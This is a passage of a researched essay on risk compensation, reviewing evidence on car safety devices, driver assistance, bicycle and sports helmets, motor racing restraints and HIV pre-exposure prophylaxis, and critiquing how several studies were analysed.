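The rise in rollovers is the best sign in these figures that people drove more dangerously. Kahane found a 49 percent rise in different cars and partly different states. Evans suspected that drivers were going slightly faster, because a small increase in speed makes a rollover much more likely. He had asked a few hundred people whether anti-lock brakes had changed their driving. None was confident they had ever driven more slowly because of them, but many said they sometimes drove faster, as Evans himself did on narrow, slush-covered roads.

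Evans also looked at driving convictions in Oregon. Owners of the 1992 models had about 18 percent more speeding convictions, relative to convictions for other offences, than owners of the 1991 models. He warned against making much of this, because people with newer cars may drive differently whatever brakes they have, and some owners had been caught in other cars.

Anti-lock brakes could also increase rollovers without anyone taking more risks. Without them, a driver who brakes in a panic slides more or less straight ahead, however she turns the wheel. With anti-lock brakes, the car goes where she steers, so a sudden jerk of the wheel can take it off the road and into a ditch. This would lower f on Evans's scale just as speeding does, even though the driver made a mistake in an emergency rather than trading safety for something else.

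Most of the evidence suggests that anti-lock brakes shifted danger from people outside the car to people inside it, the opposite of what Peltzman feared from seat belts. In a study that Vrolix describes, Farmer and colleagues found that cars with the brakes killed fewer pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, but crashes that killed their own occupants rose by 24 percent. In a much longer study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, published in 2009, Kahane and Jennifer Dang found that anti-lock brakes had cut total car crashes by 6 percent but had almost no net effect on fatal ones. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13 percent, while fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9 percent.

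Compared with Langwieder's forecast, the offset for fatal crashes is nearly complete. But nobody knows how much of the missing benefit is due to faster driving, how much to drivers swerving off the road, and how much to the forecast being too high.

Some of the missing benefit may also have gone on extra trips. Evans quotes people who would have stayed at home without the brakes.

### Stability control

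Electronic stability control uses much of the same equipment as anti-lock brakes, but its record is far better. When sensors detect that a car is starting to spin or slide wide of where the driver is steering, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line. In a 2007 study for the same American agency, Dang compared similar models with and without it. Cars with stability control had 36 percent fewer fatal crashes in which they ran off the road, and vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles with it had 70 percent fewer. The reductions in fatal rollovers were even larger.

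These are the kinds of crash that anti-lock brakes had made more common. If drivers reacted strongly to anything that helps prevent crashes, stability control should also have prevented fewer crashes than expected. But it does nothing until the driver starts to lose control, which most people rarely do. It doesn't shorten an ordinary stop or make a bend easier at normal speeds, so it gives drivers little they could use to save time. It also requires no skill from the driver.

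This supports the view that people react to what they can feel and use, rather than to crash-avoidance measures as such. It doesn't prove that nobody reacted, and in a Canadian survey published in 2009 by Christina Rudin-Brown and colleagues, some owners said stability control had changed how they drove. The engineering benefit may have been so large that a modest reaction hardly reduced it.

### Airbags and insurance claims

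Airbags make even less difference to how a car feels to drive, yet some early evidence from insurance claims suggested that they had made people drive worse. Hoffer and Millner looked at 21 car models that gained a driver's airbag as standard. The frequency of injury claims rose relative to other cars for 16 of the models, and the frequency of collision claims did so for 18.

According to Vrolix, Steven Peterson and the same two economists then studied data for more years. Two of their four year-to-year comparisons showed more injury claims after airbags were introduced, and the other two showed no effect. They also examined fatal crashes in Virginia in 1993 and concluded that drivers with airbags were more aggressive and a greater danger to others.

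It is hard to separate the effect of airbags from differences between drivers using claims data. Harless and Hoffer later suggested that rental cars might have produced the result, since renters don't own the car and often drive it in an unfamiliar place. Airbags can also cause minor injuries when they inflate, which could increase the number of injury claims, but not collisions, even if nobody drove differently.

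### The Washington drivers

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, tried to solve this problem by following individual drivers, including many who had no accidents. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State about their cars and habits and matched the answers to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. During those years, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes.

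Their model has four linked equations. Two estimate the chances that a driver's car has an airbag and that it has anti-lock brakes. The other two estimate the driver's chances of a collision that year and of an accident with a visible injury or worse. Estimating the four together takes account of hidden traits, such as caution, that might affect both what people buy and how often they crash.

To separate the effect of a device from the effect of the kind of person who buys it, the researchers used two factors that should affect the purchase but not otherwise affect accidents. These were insurance discounts for the device and whether the driver had owned another car with it. The discounts seem reasonable, but past ownership is more doubtful because a cautious driver might have chosen the same device both times, and caution also affects accidents.

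They found that careful drivers were more likely to choose the devices, and that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. Twenty years later, Maheshri and Winston still describe the study as finding that riskier driving appeared to offset the safety benefits of both devices.

The study included too few injuries to support that conclusion. Its sample had 614 accidents with only property damage, 16 with a possible injury and 16 with a visible injury or worse. The researchers grouped possible injuries with property damage, so their results for injuries depend on the last 16 accidents. On average, about 22 percent of the cars had airbags, so if airbags made no difference, three or four of those 16 accidents should have involved a car with one. If airbags prevented 40 percent of such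 injuries, the number should have been about two, and no statistical method can reliably distinguish that from three or four in so small a sample.

In a footnote, Winston and colleagues estimate that airbags reduced the chance of a visible injury by about 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 69 percent to a rise of 29 percent. They compare the 20 percent with a government prediction of up to 40 percent, which would make f about −0.5. Elsewhere in the paper they give the predicted fall in injuries as 20 percent, which would make f 0. Their best estimate therefore implies an offset of between zero and a half, although they report it as evidence of a full offset.

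The results for anti-lock brakes and collisions are based on more accidents but are almost as uncertain. The margin of error ranges from less than half as many collisions to more than twice as many. The researchers also had no record of how anyone drove, so even a precise finding of no effect could not have shown whether people had sped up or the devices had never worked very well.

The American death rate fell from 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles in 1992 to about 1.46 in 2005, while the devices spread. As further support, they wrongly say that the rate had stayed fairly constant since 1992.

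### Cars that warn, brake and steer

Many newer cars have cameras and radar that monitor the road. Some just warn the driver when she drifts out of her lane or gets too close to the car in front. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if she doesn't respond in time, and lane keeping steers the car back between the lines.

Crash studies have found that automatic emergency braking prevents many rear-end crashes. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead half as often as the same models without them. They were hit from behind 20 percent more often, much as cars with anti-lock brakes had been. A larger American study, published jointly by carmakers and the government in January 2025, found that emergency braking prevented 46 percent of crashes into the vehicle ahead in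 models from 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. An earlier study by the same partnership found that lane-keeping systems prevented only about 8 percent of crashes in which a car left the road.

If drivers had relied on emergency braking and stopped looking ahead, the benefit would probably have been much smaller. Like stability control, emergency braking rarely does anything a driver notices. But the studies count only the kind of crash each system is meant to prevent, so they could miss extra risks that drivers take in other situations because they feel protected.

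Drivers might respond to safety systems by speeding more. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) compared all the speeding tickets that Israeli police issued to private cars in 2018 with the safety systems in each car model. The study covered 2.6 million cars across 6,318 models and looked at three systems, which warn drivers when they leave their lane, get too close to the vehicle in front, or are near a pedestrian or cyclist.

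Models with these systems had 11 to 14 percent more speeding tickets, after allowing for the number of cars, the distance driven and the type of car. Israeli cars averaged about one speeding ticket a year for every 20 cars, so the increase is roughly six tickets a year for every 1,000 cars. The researchers also used parking tickets to identify drivers who tend to break rules, and found the link only among models with many parking tickets.

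That could mean that warnings make reckless drivers more reckless without affecting careful ones, but the study compares car models, not the same drivers before and after. Cars with warning systems tend to be newer and often more powerful, and the analysis did not directly control for age or power. Parking ticket counts are also a poor measure of recklessness, because a model with more cars on the road gets more tickets. Maheshri and Winston add that police miss most speeding, so tickets understate how much risk people take.

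Vertlib and colleagues describe a computer simulation by Yue and colleagues, which suggests that driver assistance could be almost 50 percent less effective than in ideal figures but would still prevent 13 to 30 percent of crashes. Maheshri and Winston are usually sceptical of such claims, but they now accept, citing a study they published with Yu in 2025, that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths. They took a much less favourable view of airbags and anti-lock brakes in 2006.

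### Risk compensation, inattention and over-trust

With partial automation, the car steers and keeps its distance for long stretches, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Highway Loss Data Institute reported little evidence that such systems from Nissan and BMW prevented crashes beyond those the cars' other safety features already prevented. Some Nissans with partial automation crashed less often, but this was also true on slower roads, where drivers seldom use it.

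Several kinds of behaviour could hide a benefit here. A driver may use the system to go faster, knowing roughly what she is risking, which is risk compensation in the ordinary sense. She may stop paying attention because she has nothing to do, even if she doesn't feel any safer. Or she may trust the system to handle something it can't, which is a false sense of security like the one Evans blamed at painted crossings.

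Samuel Monfort and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2022 that drivers were 24 percent more likely to exceed the speed limit on motorways when using lane centring or adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. They studied only free-flowing traffic, so congestion can't explain the difference, but drivers may turn these systems on when they already mean to go fast.

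Inattention affects how quickly drivers react. In a test-track experiment by Rudin-Brown and Parker, which Vrolix describes, 18 people had to press the brake whenever they saw the brake lights of the car ahead. With adaptive cruise control on, they responded within a safe time about a third less often. Ian Reagan and colleagues later gave 20 volunteers cars with driver assistance for a month. By the end of the month, those whose cars could also steer were more than twice as likely to look at a phone or take both hands off the wheel as they were at the beginning. They had learned that nothing usually went wrong, like Fuller's driver who learns to brake late.

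Over-trust is clearest in situations a system was not designed to handle. In a Swedish simulator study by Nilsson, drivers using adaptive cruise control approached a stationary queue, which the system could not detect. They braked too late and hit the queue more often than drivers without the system, although the researchers had told them about this limitation. In another simulator study, by Stanton and colleagues, the system failed without warning and four of the twelve drivers hit the car in front.

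Real crashes often involve more than one of these. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation system. The agency had found 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. It blamed a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Some drivers may have believed that the car would stop, while others may have looked away even though they knew it might not.

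The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road can catch inattention, but it won't stop an attentive driver from going 20 km/h over the limit. Carmakers could address that by making the assistance system switch off above the limit. Clearer names and instructions may reduce over-trust, although the drivers in Nilsson's study had been told what their system couldn't do and still hit the queue.

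## Helmets and protective gear in cycling and sport

Like a seat belt, a cycle helmet helps only in a crash, so Evans would expect cyclists to ride much the same with or without one. But a rider can feel the helmet for the whole trip and is free to go faster, so helmets meet some of Hedlund's conditions for compensation. John Adams and Mayer Hillman argued in 2001 that helmets lead cyclists to take more risks, and opponents of helmet laws have used the argument ever since.

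People who say that helmets backfire may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that cyclists ride more dangerously in a helmet, that drivers take less care around helmeted cyclists, or that wearing a helmet makes people more willing to take risks of every kind, including risks it can't protect them from.

### Riding with and without a helmet

In *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (2011), Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg had 35 volunteers in Oslo ride 400 metres downhill, once with a helmet and once without. People who usually wore a helmet rode more slowly without one and said they felt in more danger. People who didn't usually wear one rode at the same speed both times and felt no different. In 2013, Fyhri and Phillips found the same pattern in 27 cyclists, whom they asked to steer with one hand to make any effect of the helmet easier to see.

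The researchers thought the habitual wearers had been compensating by riding faster because their helmets made them feel safer. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019) reply in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* that this is a logical mistake, since slowing down without a helmet doesn't show that people speed up when they start wearing one. They are right about helmet laws, which affect people who don't already wear helmets, and those riders did not speed up. But the habitual wearers' behaviour is still relevant, because someone who had gradually learned to ride faster in a helmet would slow down without it. So would someone who merely felt uneasy without familiar equipment, although that person would probably return to normal speed after a few days without it.

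One way to separate these explanations is to give helmets to people who don't normally wear them and see whether they speed up as they get used to them. Sundfør, Fyhri and colleagues (2016), in *Still no risk compensation for bicycle helmets*, tried this with 31 cyclists, who rode 2.4 km downhill with and without a helmet, spent up to two hours getting used to the helmet on another route, and then repeated the test. In the repeat test, their speeds with and without the helmet differed by only 0.3 km/h on average, and the margin of error allows for an increase of at most about 1.5 km/h. The researchers concluded that helmets were unlikely to cause risk compensation. That seems fair for a first outing, but two hours is a short time to form a habit. Weber, Sundfør and Fyhri (2017) thought the question needed experiments lasting several weeks.

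Antoine Messiah and colleagues recruited 1,798 people in Bordeaux who were borrowing bicycles for at least four months, gave free helmets to some of them at random, and filmed them at five places in the city. Men with helmets averaged 19.2 km/h and men without them 16.8 km/h. Women rode at about the same speed with or without helmets. Messiah and colleagues called this moderate risk compensation among men, too small to cancel the helmet's protection.

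Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* that the Bordeaux figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Men wore helmets in only 5.1 percent of the observations, about 60 in all. Nobody measured the cyclists' speeds before handing out the helmets, so the men who chose to wear them may already have been fast riders. Or a man may have ridden slowly to work without a helmet, to avoid arriving sweaty, and worn it for a fast ride at the weekend. Giving out the helmets at random doesn't solve this problem, because Messiah and colleagues compared men who wore helmets with men who didn't, regardless of who had been given one.

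Radun and colleagues found 20 publications that cited the Bordeaux study, and 15 of them presented it as evidence of risk compensation. Two of the critics admitted making the same mistake in an earlier report.

Trip length also mattered in Germany. For *Risk compensation?*, Schleinitz, Petzoldt and Gehlert (2018) recorded 3,416 everyday trips by 76 cyclists in and around Chemnitz, using a camera that showed whether the rider wore a helmet. Riders averaged 16.1 km/h with a helmet and 15.0 without. But the trips with a helmet were also longer, at 4.5 km against 2.7, and people rode faster on longer trips. After allowing for trip length and the rider's age, sex and type of bicycle, the researchers found no significant link between helmets and speed.

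Their figures don't quite support that conclusion for men. The model lets the effect of a helmet vary with the rider and the trip, and the effect they tested is the one for a woman aged zero on a trip of zero length. The same model implies that a 54-year-old man riding 3.7 km on an ordinary bicycle goes about 1.2 km/h faster with a helmet, while a woman of that age goes at almost the same speed with or without one. A second version of the analysis doesn't show the same contrast between men and women, and the men may have worn helmets on their faster rides. So the study is poor evidence that men compensate, but it doesn't rule out that they do.

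### Eighteen studies against two

Esmaeilikia and colleagues searched the published research and found 23 studies with original data on helmets and risky behaviour. They judged that two supported the idea that helmets go with riskier behaviour, three gave mixed results and 18 did not support it. In ten of the studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than non-wearers.

This count is weaker evidence about risk compensation than it seems. One of the two supporting studies was about drivers and the other about a computer game, so neither measured how cyclists ride. Most of the 18 compared people who had chosen to wear a helmet with people who hadn't. In one, schoolchildren who rode without helmets scored higher on a scale that covered drinking, smoking, truancy and bullying. In another, from San Francisco, 37 percent of helmeted cyclists in collisions with motor vehicles were at fault, against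 55 percent of those without helmets. These are selection effects, as in research on seat belts, and they could hide a small increase in risk-taking from wearing a helmet.

Only three of the 23 studies compared the same cyclists with and without a helmet, and the Norwegian researchers conducted all three. The review counts them all against risk compensation, although the researchers saw some support for it in the first two.

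Esmaeilikia and colleagues also argue that if helmeted cyclists ride more safely, helmets are probably more effective than crash studies suggest. That would follow only if wearing a helmet made people ride more carefully. If careful people are simply more likely to buy helmets, the helmets aren't the reason they crash less. Careful riders may also have milder crashes, in which case crash studies could overestimate how well helmets protect the head.

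Some of the most useful evidence on helmet laws comes from a government report that the review excluded because it had not been peer reviewed. In New South Wales, helmet use among cyclists aged 16 and over rose from 25 to 77 percent between 1990 and 1991, when the state made helmets compulsory. Observers found that slightly more cyclists obeyed the traffic rules after the law. As with Newfoundland's seat belt law, most of the people who started using the equipment had not wanted it enough to use it voluntarily. However, some Australians gave up cycling when helmets became compulsory. If they were the less careful riders, a larger share of cyclists would have obeyed the rules without anyone riding differently.

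Selection also complicates comparisons of e-scooter riders with and without helmets. In a study of Brisbane published in 2021, Narelle Haworth and colleagues found that about 61 percent of people on hired e-scooters wore a helmet correctly, compared with 95 percent of people riding their own. Such a comparison there would largely be between owners and hirers, many of whom are less experienced. Hire companies also limit their scooters' speed, so a hirer who feels safer in a helmet has less chance to speed up than a cyclist going downhill.

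Vertlib and colleagues cite one study in which motorcyclists with helmets tended to speed more, after allowing for how aware they were of the risks. They also cite research linking American helmet laws to 29 to 33 percent fewer deaths. Both findings could be right if faster riding offsets only part of the helmets' benefit.

### How closely drivers pass

Even if cyclists ride no differently with a helmet on, they could lose some of its benefit if drivers take less care around them. To test this for *Drivers overtaking bicyclists*, Walker (2007) rode 320 km around Salisbury and Bristol with a hidden sensor that recorded how close each vehicle came. Every few kilometres he changed whether he wore a helmet or how far he rode from the kerb. Across 2,355 passes, drivers came an average of 8.5 cm closer when he wore the helmet. A bus and a lorry hit him during the experiment, both times while he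 was wearing it.

Walker suggested two explanations. Drivers may have thought the helmet would protect him if they hit him, which would be an unusual kind of risk compensation because the driver would be taking more risk in response to the cyclist's protection. Or they may have assumed that a cyclist in a helmet was experienced and unlikely to wobble, as drivers had said in an earlier British study. Walker also recorded 281 passes on one road, sometimes with his own short hair showing and sometimes in a long wig that made him look like a woman from behind. Drivers left about 14 cm more room when he wore the wig, so they seem to react to a cyclist's appearance even when it has nothing to do with protection.

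Walker was the only cyclist in the experiment, and he always knew whether he was wearing the helmet, so he could have ridden slightly differently without meaning to. Newspapers also overstated his findings. The Independent's *Vehicles 'drive closer to cyclists wearing helmets'* reported research suggesting that cyclists in helmets were "more likely to be knocked down". Walker had measured passing distances, and two collisions are far too few to show a pattern.

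Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed Walker's data. Walker had ridden right beside the kerb more often without his helmet than with it, and drivers left the most room there. When they adjusted for his distance from the kerb, vehicle size and city, the difference in passing distance with and without the helmet shrank to 5.8 cm.

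Olivier and Walter then asked whether the difference was dangerous. They defined a close pass as one of less than a metre, the minimum distance that road safety advice often tells drivers to leave cyclists. The table is based on their unadjusted counts.

| Room the driver left | With helmet | Without helmet |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 m | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| 1 to 1.5 m | 45.6% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 to 2 m | 39.6% | 42.1% |
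| More than 2 m | 9.6% | 14.9% |

The clearest change is that fewer drivers left Walker a very wide gap when he wore the helmet. The difference in passes under a metre could easily be due to chance, and Olivier and Walter concluded that helmets were not associated with close passing.

Walker and Robinson (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, replied that sorting the passes into "close" and "not close" discarded most of the information about drivers' behaviour. They said there were too few close passes to detect a change, and that a slightly different definition of "close" would have reversed the result. They calculated that passing distances overall were 0.23 standard deviations shorter with a helmet. They also argued that near misses and collisions lie on a continuum, so if drivers generally leave a little less room, a few of the closest passes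 could become collisions.

The two sides therefore agree that drivers came a few centimetres closer on average, but disagree about which distance matters. Walker and Robinson have the better statistical argument. Olivier and Walter's own calculations imply that researchers would need about 14,000 passes to detect a small effect on passes under a metre, six times as many as Walker recorded. Olivier and Walter did find a significant difference when they set the limit at 1.5 metres. They also blamed Walker's result partly on his sample being too large, but a large sample makes small real differences easier to detect without creating false ones.

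But Olivier and Walter are probably right that the danger comes from the few drivers who pass very close. A driver who leaves 2.1 metres instead of 2.2 puts nobody at risk. Only 13 vehicles came within 75 cm of Walker, seven when he was wearing the helmet and six when he wasn't. In a separate study, mentioned in road.cc's *Study still indicates drivers give cyclists wearing helmets less room*, Walker found that some drivers pass too closely whatever the cyclist wears. If the most dangerous drivers hardly notice what a cyclist looks like, a small change in the average distance may have little effect on collisions.

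### A helmet indoors

The broadest claim about helmets comes from an experiment that involved no cycling. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told 80 people that they would do computer tasks while a device on their heads tracked their eye movements. The device recorded nothing, but attaching it to headgear gave the researchers an excuse to have each person wear either a cycle helmet or a baseball cap, assigned at random. They never described the helmet as safety equipment.

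In the main task, people pressed a button to inflate a balloon on a screen. Each press earned more imaginary money, but the balloon could burst at any point up to the 128th press, and people lost the money if it burst before they banked it. Over 30 balloons, the people in helmets averaged 40.4 presses on the ones that didn't burst, against 31.1 for the people in caps, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. The helmet group also scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about their appetite for thrills and new experiences, but the two groups did not differ in anxiety. Gamble and Walker suggested that the helmet had unconsciously reminded people of safety, and that this made them bolder in general.

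If they are right, Hedlund's conditions are too narrow, because people reacted to protection they may not have thought about, in a task where it was useless. The researchers chose a harmless task on purpose, so BHSI, an American group that promotes cycle helmets, rather misses the point when it objects that the wearers had nothing to feel safe from. The questionnaire result is more troubling because, as Esmaeilikia and colleagues note, psychologists treat sensation seeking as a lasting trait, which shouldn't change when someone puts on a helmet. Gamble and Walker did not measure it beforehand, so the helmet group may have included more thrill-seekers by chance. The experimenters also knew who was wearing a helmet, and could have influenced people without realising it.

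The balloon task is also an odd measure of recklessness, because the people in helmets took more risk but also played better. If the balloon is equally likely to burst at each press from the 1st to the 128th, the best plan is to stop at 64. Both groups stopped far too early, and someone who always stopped at 40 would earn about a sixth more than someone who always stopped at 31.

Barbara Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea again in 2019, using a different gambling game and recording people's brain activity. Unlike Gamble and Walker, they did not find that people in helmets took more risks overall. But the helmet wearers paid less attention to how risky each option was, and showed a weaker brain signal that the researchers associate with self-control. Neither experiment provides much evidence about how people behave in traffic.

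### Skiing

Skiers choose their own speed and run, so they can easily compensate for wearing a helmet. In 2005 Jasper Shealy and colleagues reported that people with helmets averaged about 46 km/h on American slopes, measured by radar, and people without them about 41 km/h. But when Michael Scott and colleagues surveyed skiers and snowboarders in western North America, helmet wearers were, if anything, less likely to say that they went fast. Lana Ružić and Anton Tudor found that men in Croatia who wore helmets reported taking more risks, but Gerhard Ruedl and colleagues found no such link in Austria.

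All of these results could reflect differences in who chooses to wear a helmet. Expert skiers go faster and often own more equipment, so helmet wearers will be faster on average where experts are the main buyers, and slower where the main buyers are cautious beginners and parents. Radar measures speed more reliably than self-reports do, but it can't show how fast the same person would have skied without a helmet.

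Brent Hagel and colleagues studied ski injuries in Quebec. If helmets led people to ski faster, helmet wearers should have more violent crashes and worse injuries to parts of the body that a helmet doesn't cover. The researchers found no sign of either. But they compared only people who had already been hurt, so they could have missed helmet wearers crashing more often. Police records can similarly miss more frequent crashes among people who wear seat belts.

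Helmet use among American skiers and snowboarders rose from about 25 percent in the winter of 2002–03 to over 80 percent by the late 2010s, yet about 40 people still died each year. This may be because manufacturers test ski helmets at speeds of little more than 20 km/h, and skiers who die have often hit a tree at two or three times that speed. That explanation is simpler than complete compensation, which Wilde might have seen in these figures. Helmets do much more to prevent less severe head injuries. In a Norwegian study published in 2006, Sulheim and colleagues estimated that helmets reduced the risk of head injury by 60 percent.

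### Children in protective gear

Barbara Morrongiello and colleagues avoided the selection problem by testing the same children twice. In 2007 they reported that children aged 7 to 12 ran an obstacle course faster with safety gear than without it, and tripped, fell and bumped into things more often. This is some of the clearest evidence of risk compensation outside driving. The study doesn't show that the gear did more harm than good, since a child in padding may fall more often and still be hurt less.

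Parents may also respond to safety gear. In an earlier study, Morrongiello and Major found that parents would let their children take greater risks when the children were wearing it. If a parent lets a child in a helmet ride down a steeper hill, the child bears the risk. The parent may not know how little the helmet protects the rest of the body, and a six-year-old probably can't correct that mistake.

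### American football

Better helmets changed how people played American football. As players got hard plastic helmets and face masks in the mid-twentieth century, they could hit opponents head first without hurting their own faces and skulls, a technique known as spearing that coaches taught. Joseph Torg and colleagues compared injuries from around 1960 with those from the early 1970s and found that deaths from head injuries had fallen but neck injuries that left players paralysed had more than doubled.

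Some of that increase may have come from better reporting or more people playing. But in 1976 the authorities kept helmets in school and college games and banned spearing, the dangerous behaviour that helmets had made possible. The number of players permanently paralysed each year fell from 34 to 5 by 1984.

A small trial published in 2015 suggests that players still hit with their heads more because they wear helmets. Erik Swartz and colleagues fitted 50 college players with sensors and had half of them practise some tackling drills without helmets. By the end of the season, that half was taking about 28 percent fewer blows to the head per session than the others, although everyone wore helmets in matches. The drills may have worked partly as extra coaching, but they also gave players a reason to keep their heads out of the way.

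### Motor racing

Motor racing avoids some of the problems that made Peltzman's study hard to interpret. Officials record every crash and serious injury, each driver covers a known distance, and organisers can require a device in every car at once, so its use isn't limited to cautious drivers.

In a 2007 study of NASCAR, the main American stock car series, Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit estimated how likely a driver was to be hurt in a crash as the cars changed over the years. They found that drivers raced more recklessly when that chance was lower. In 2011, Joel Potter reported a similar reaction among Formula One drivers.

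In October 2001, NASCAR made drivers wear head and neck restraints, which stop the head from whipping forward in a crash. Several drivers had died from fractures at the base of the skull, including the NASCAR champion Dale Earnhardt that February. Adam Pope and Robert Tollison found in 2010 that there were more accidents per race after the rule, while serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared.

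The restraint has no effect until a crash, and Evans found that drivers on ordinary roads reacted little to devices of this kind. Racing drivers have stronger reasons to react. They have known colleagues who died, and thinking about crashes is part of their job. A slightly bolder move can also win them a place and a lot of money, while a commuter who brakes a little later gains a few seconds at most.

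The rise in accidents may also have had other causes. NASCAR brought in energy-absorbing walls over the following years, which could have both encouraged further risk-taking and prevented some of the injuries. From 2004 it added laps to many races that would otherwise have finished slowly behind a safety car, and drivers often crash as they fight for places in those laps.

Even if the restraint caused the whole rise in crashes, drivers were still much safer, since serious injuries almost disappeared. But team owners paid for more wrecked cars, and people the device didn't protect, such as trackside marshals, faced more crashes.

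## HIV prevention, vaccines and face masks

Doctors worried about this kind of reaction long before they borrowed the term "risk compensation" from road safety. In *Give PrEP a chance*, Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) describe the same fear about the contraceptive pill, treatment for syphilis, clean needles for people who inject drugs, and the morning-after pill. Each time, critics expected people to take more risks because the consequences had become milder. In 2006 Michael Cassell and colleagues asked in the British Medical Journal whether risk compensation would be the "Achilles' heel" of new ways to prevent HIV.

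Medical researchers have two advantages over people who study road safety. They can often assign the protection at random, which is rarely possible with a traffic law or a car safety feature. They can also count infections that the protection doesn't prevent. A drug against HIV doesn't prevent chlamydia, gonorrhoea or syphilis, which spread through much the same behaviour, so researchers can use these infections to get some idea of how behaviour has changed without relying on what people say about their sex lives. HIV infections show how much of the drug's benefit remains after any change in behaviour.

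### Why the first trials could miss the reaction

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, means taking drugs in advance to avoid catching HIV. *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis* (2013) describes a French survey in which up to 27 percent of gay and bisexual men said they might stop using condoms if they could get PrEP, and 42 percent said they might use them less. Yet none of the trials completed by then had found that people became less careful.

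Most of those trials were blinded, meaning that some people took the drug and others a placebo, and nobody knew who had which. Any change in behaviour should affect both groups equally, so comparing them is a good way to measure what the drug does in the body, but it can't show whether people change their behaviour because they feel protected. In Evans's terms, a blinded trial measures something close to the engineering estimate. People in such a trial also have less reason to change their behaviour, since they may be taking a placebo and nobody yet knows whether the drug works.

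The iPrEx trial enrolled 2,499 gay and bisexual men and transgender women in six countries. People given PrEP had 44 percent fewer HIV infections than people given a placebo. Participants were not told which pill they had, so Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, tested for risk compensation by asking them which one they thought they were taking. Those who believed they had PrEP were no more likely to start having receptive anal sex without a condom than those who believed they had the placebo. Syphilis became less common in both groups.

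But 65 percent of the people asked said they didn't know which pill they had. Only about 8 percent believed both that they had the real drug and that it worked well. Everyone also had monthly counselling about safer sex, which could have offset a small increase in risk-taking. So taking part in the trial didn't make people reckless, but the result is weak evidence of what people do when a doctor tells them they are well protected.

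Marcus and colleagues also found a selection effect. Participants who believed they were taking the real drug had averaged 13 receptive partners in the three months before the trial, compared with 8 for those who believed they were taking the placebo. A researcher who collected data only after the trial began could easily have attributed this difference to PrEP.

### A trial in which everyone knew

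Rojas Castro and colleagues point out that an ideal test would compare people who believed a drug protected them with people who believed it didn't, but that deceiving people like this would be unethical. An open-label trial, in which everyone knows what they are taking, comes fairly close without the deception. *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* (McCormack, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) reports such a trial at 13 sexual health clinics in England. The researchers recruited 544 men who had recently had anal sex without a condom. They gave PrEP to a randomly chosen half immediately and asked the other half to wait a year.

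Three men in the first group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the waiting group. PrEP cut the infection rate by 86 percent, and the trial's steering committee ended the wait early.

Dividing 86 by the 44 percent from iPrEx would give an f of about +0.95, as if the men's reactions had nearly doubled the benefit. The trials took place in different countries, so the figure means little by itself, but it shows that knowing about a protection can help as well as harm. Many people in iPrEx hadn't taken their pills regularly, whereas men who knew they had a real drug had a better reason to take it. Using instead the 96 to 99 percent protection that researchers estimate for daily use gives an f of about −0.1. Even that small loss probably had nothing to do with extra sex, because one of the three infected men seems to have caught HIV before he started PrEP, and the other two had apparently not been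 taking it.

Some men did change their behaviour. After a year, 21 percent of those given PrEP at once reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners in the previous three months, compared with 12 percent of those who had to wait. A quarter of the men didn't return the questionnaire, but this is still fairly good evidence of risk compensation, because the men were assigned to the two groups at random.

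### How HIV can fall while other infections rise

Suppose that without PrEP, 1,000 men would get 90 HIV infections a year, the rate in PROUD's waiting group, and 500 other sexually transmitted infections. For the same amount of sex, PrEP prevents 90 percent of the HIV infections and none of the other infections. The table also shows what happens if the men react to PrEP by having twice as much sex without condoms, assuming that infections rise in proportion.

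| | HIV infections | Other infections |
|---|---|---|
| No PrEP | 90 | 500 |
| PrEP, same behaviour | 9 | 500 |
| PrEP, twice as much sex without condoms | 18 | 1,000 |

HIV infections fall by 80 percent instead of 90, so f is about −0.11. Other infections double. The men would need to have ten times as much sex without condoms as before to cancel the benefit against HIV, but a much smaller increase would cause a serious rise in gonorrhoea.

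In practice, other infections would probably rise by less than this, because condoms don't stop all of them and gonorrhoea also spreads through oral sex, for which few men use condoms.

People's behaviour has even less scope to undo the protection from the newest HIV prevention drug, lenacapavir, because it is injected only twice a year and there is no daily pill to forget. According to the conference report *The science at HIVR4P 2024*, people who received it in a blinded trial had 96 percent fewer HIV infections than researchers would have expected without PrEP, and 89 percent fewer than people on daily pills. *Abstracts From AIDS 2026, the 26th International AIDS Conference* reports that it remained highly effective through a further year in which people knew which drug they were getting.

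### Do people on PrEP catch more of the other infections?

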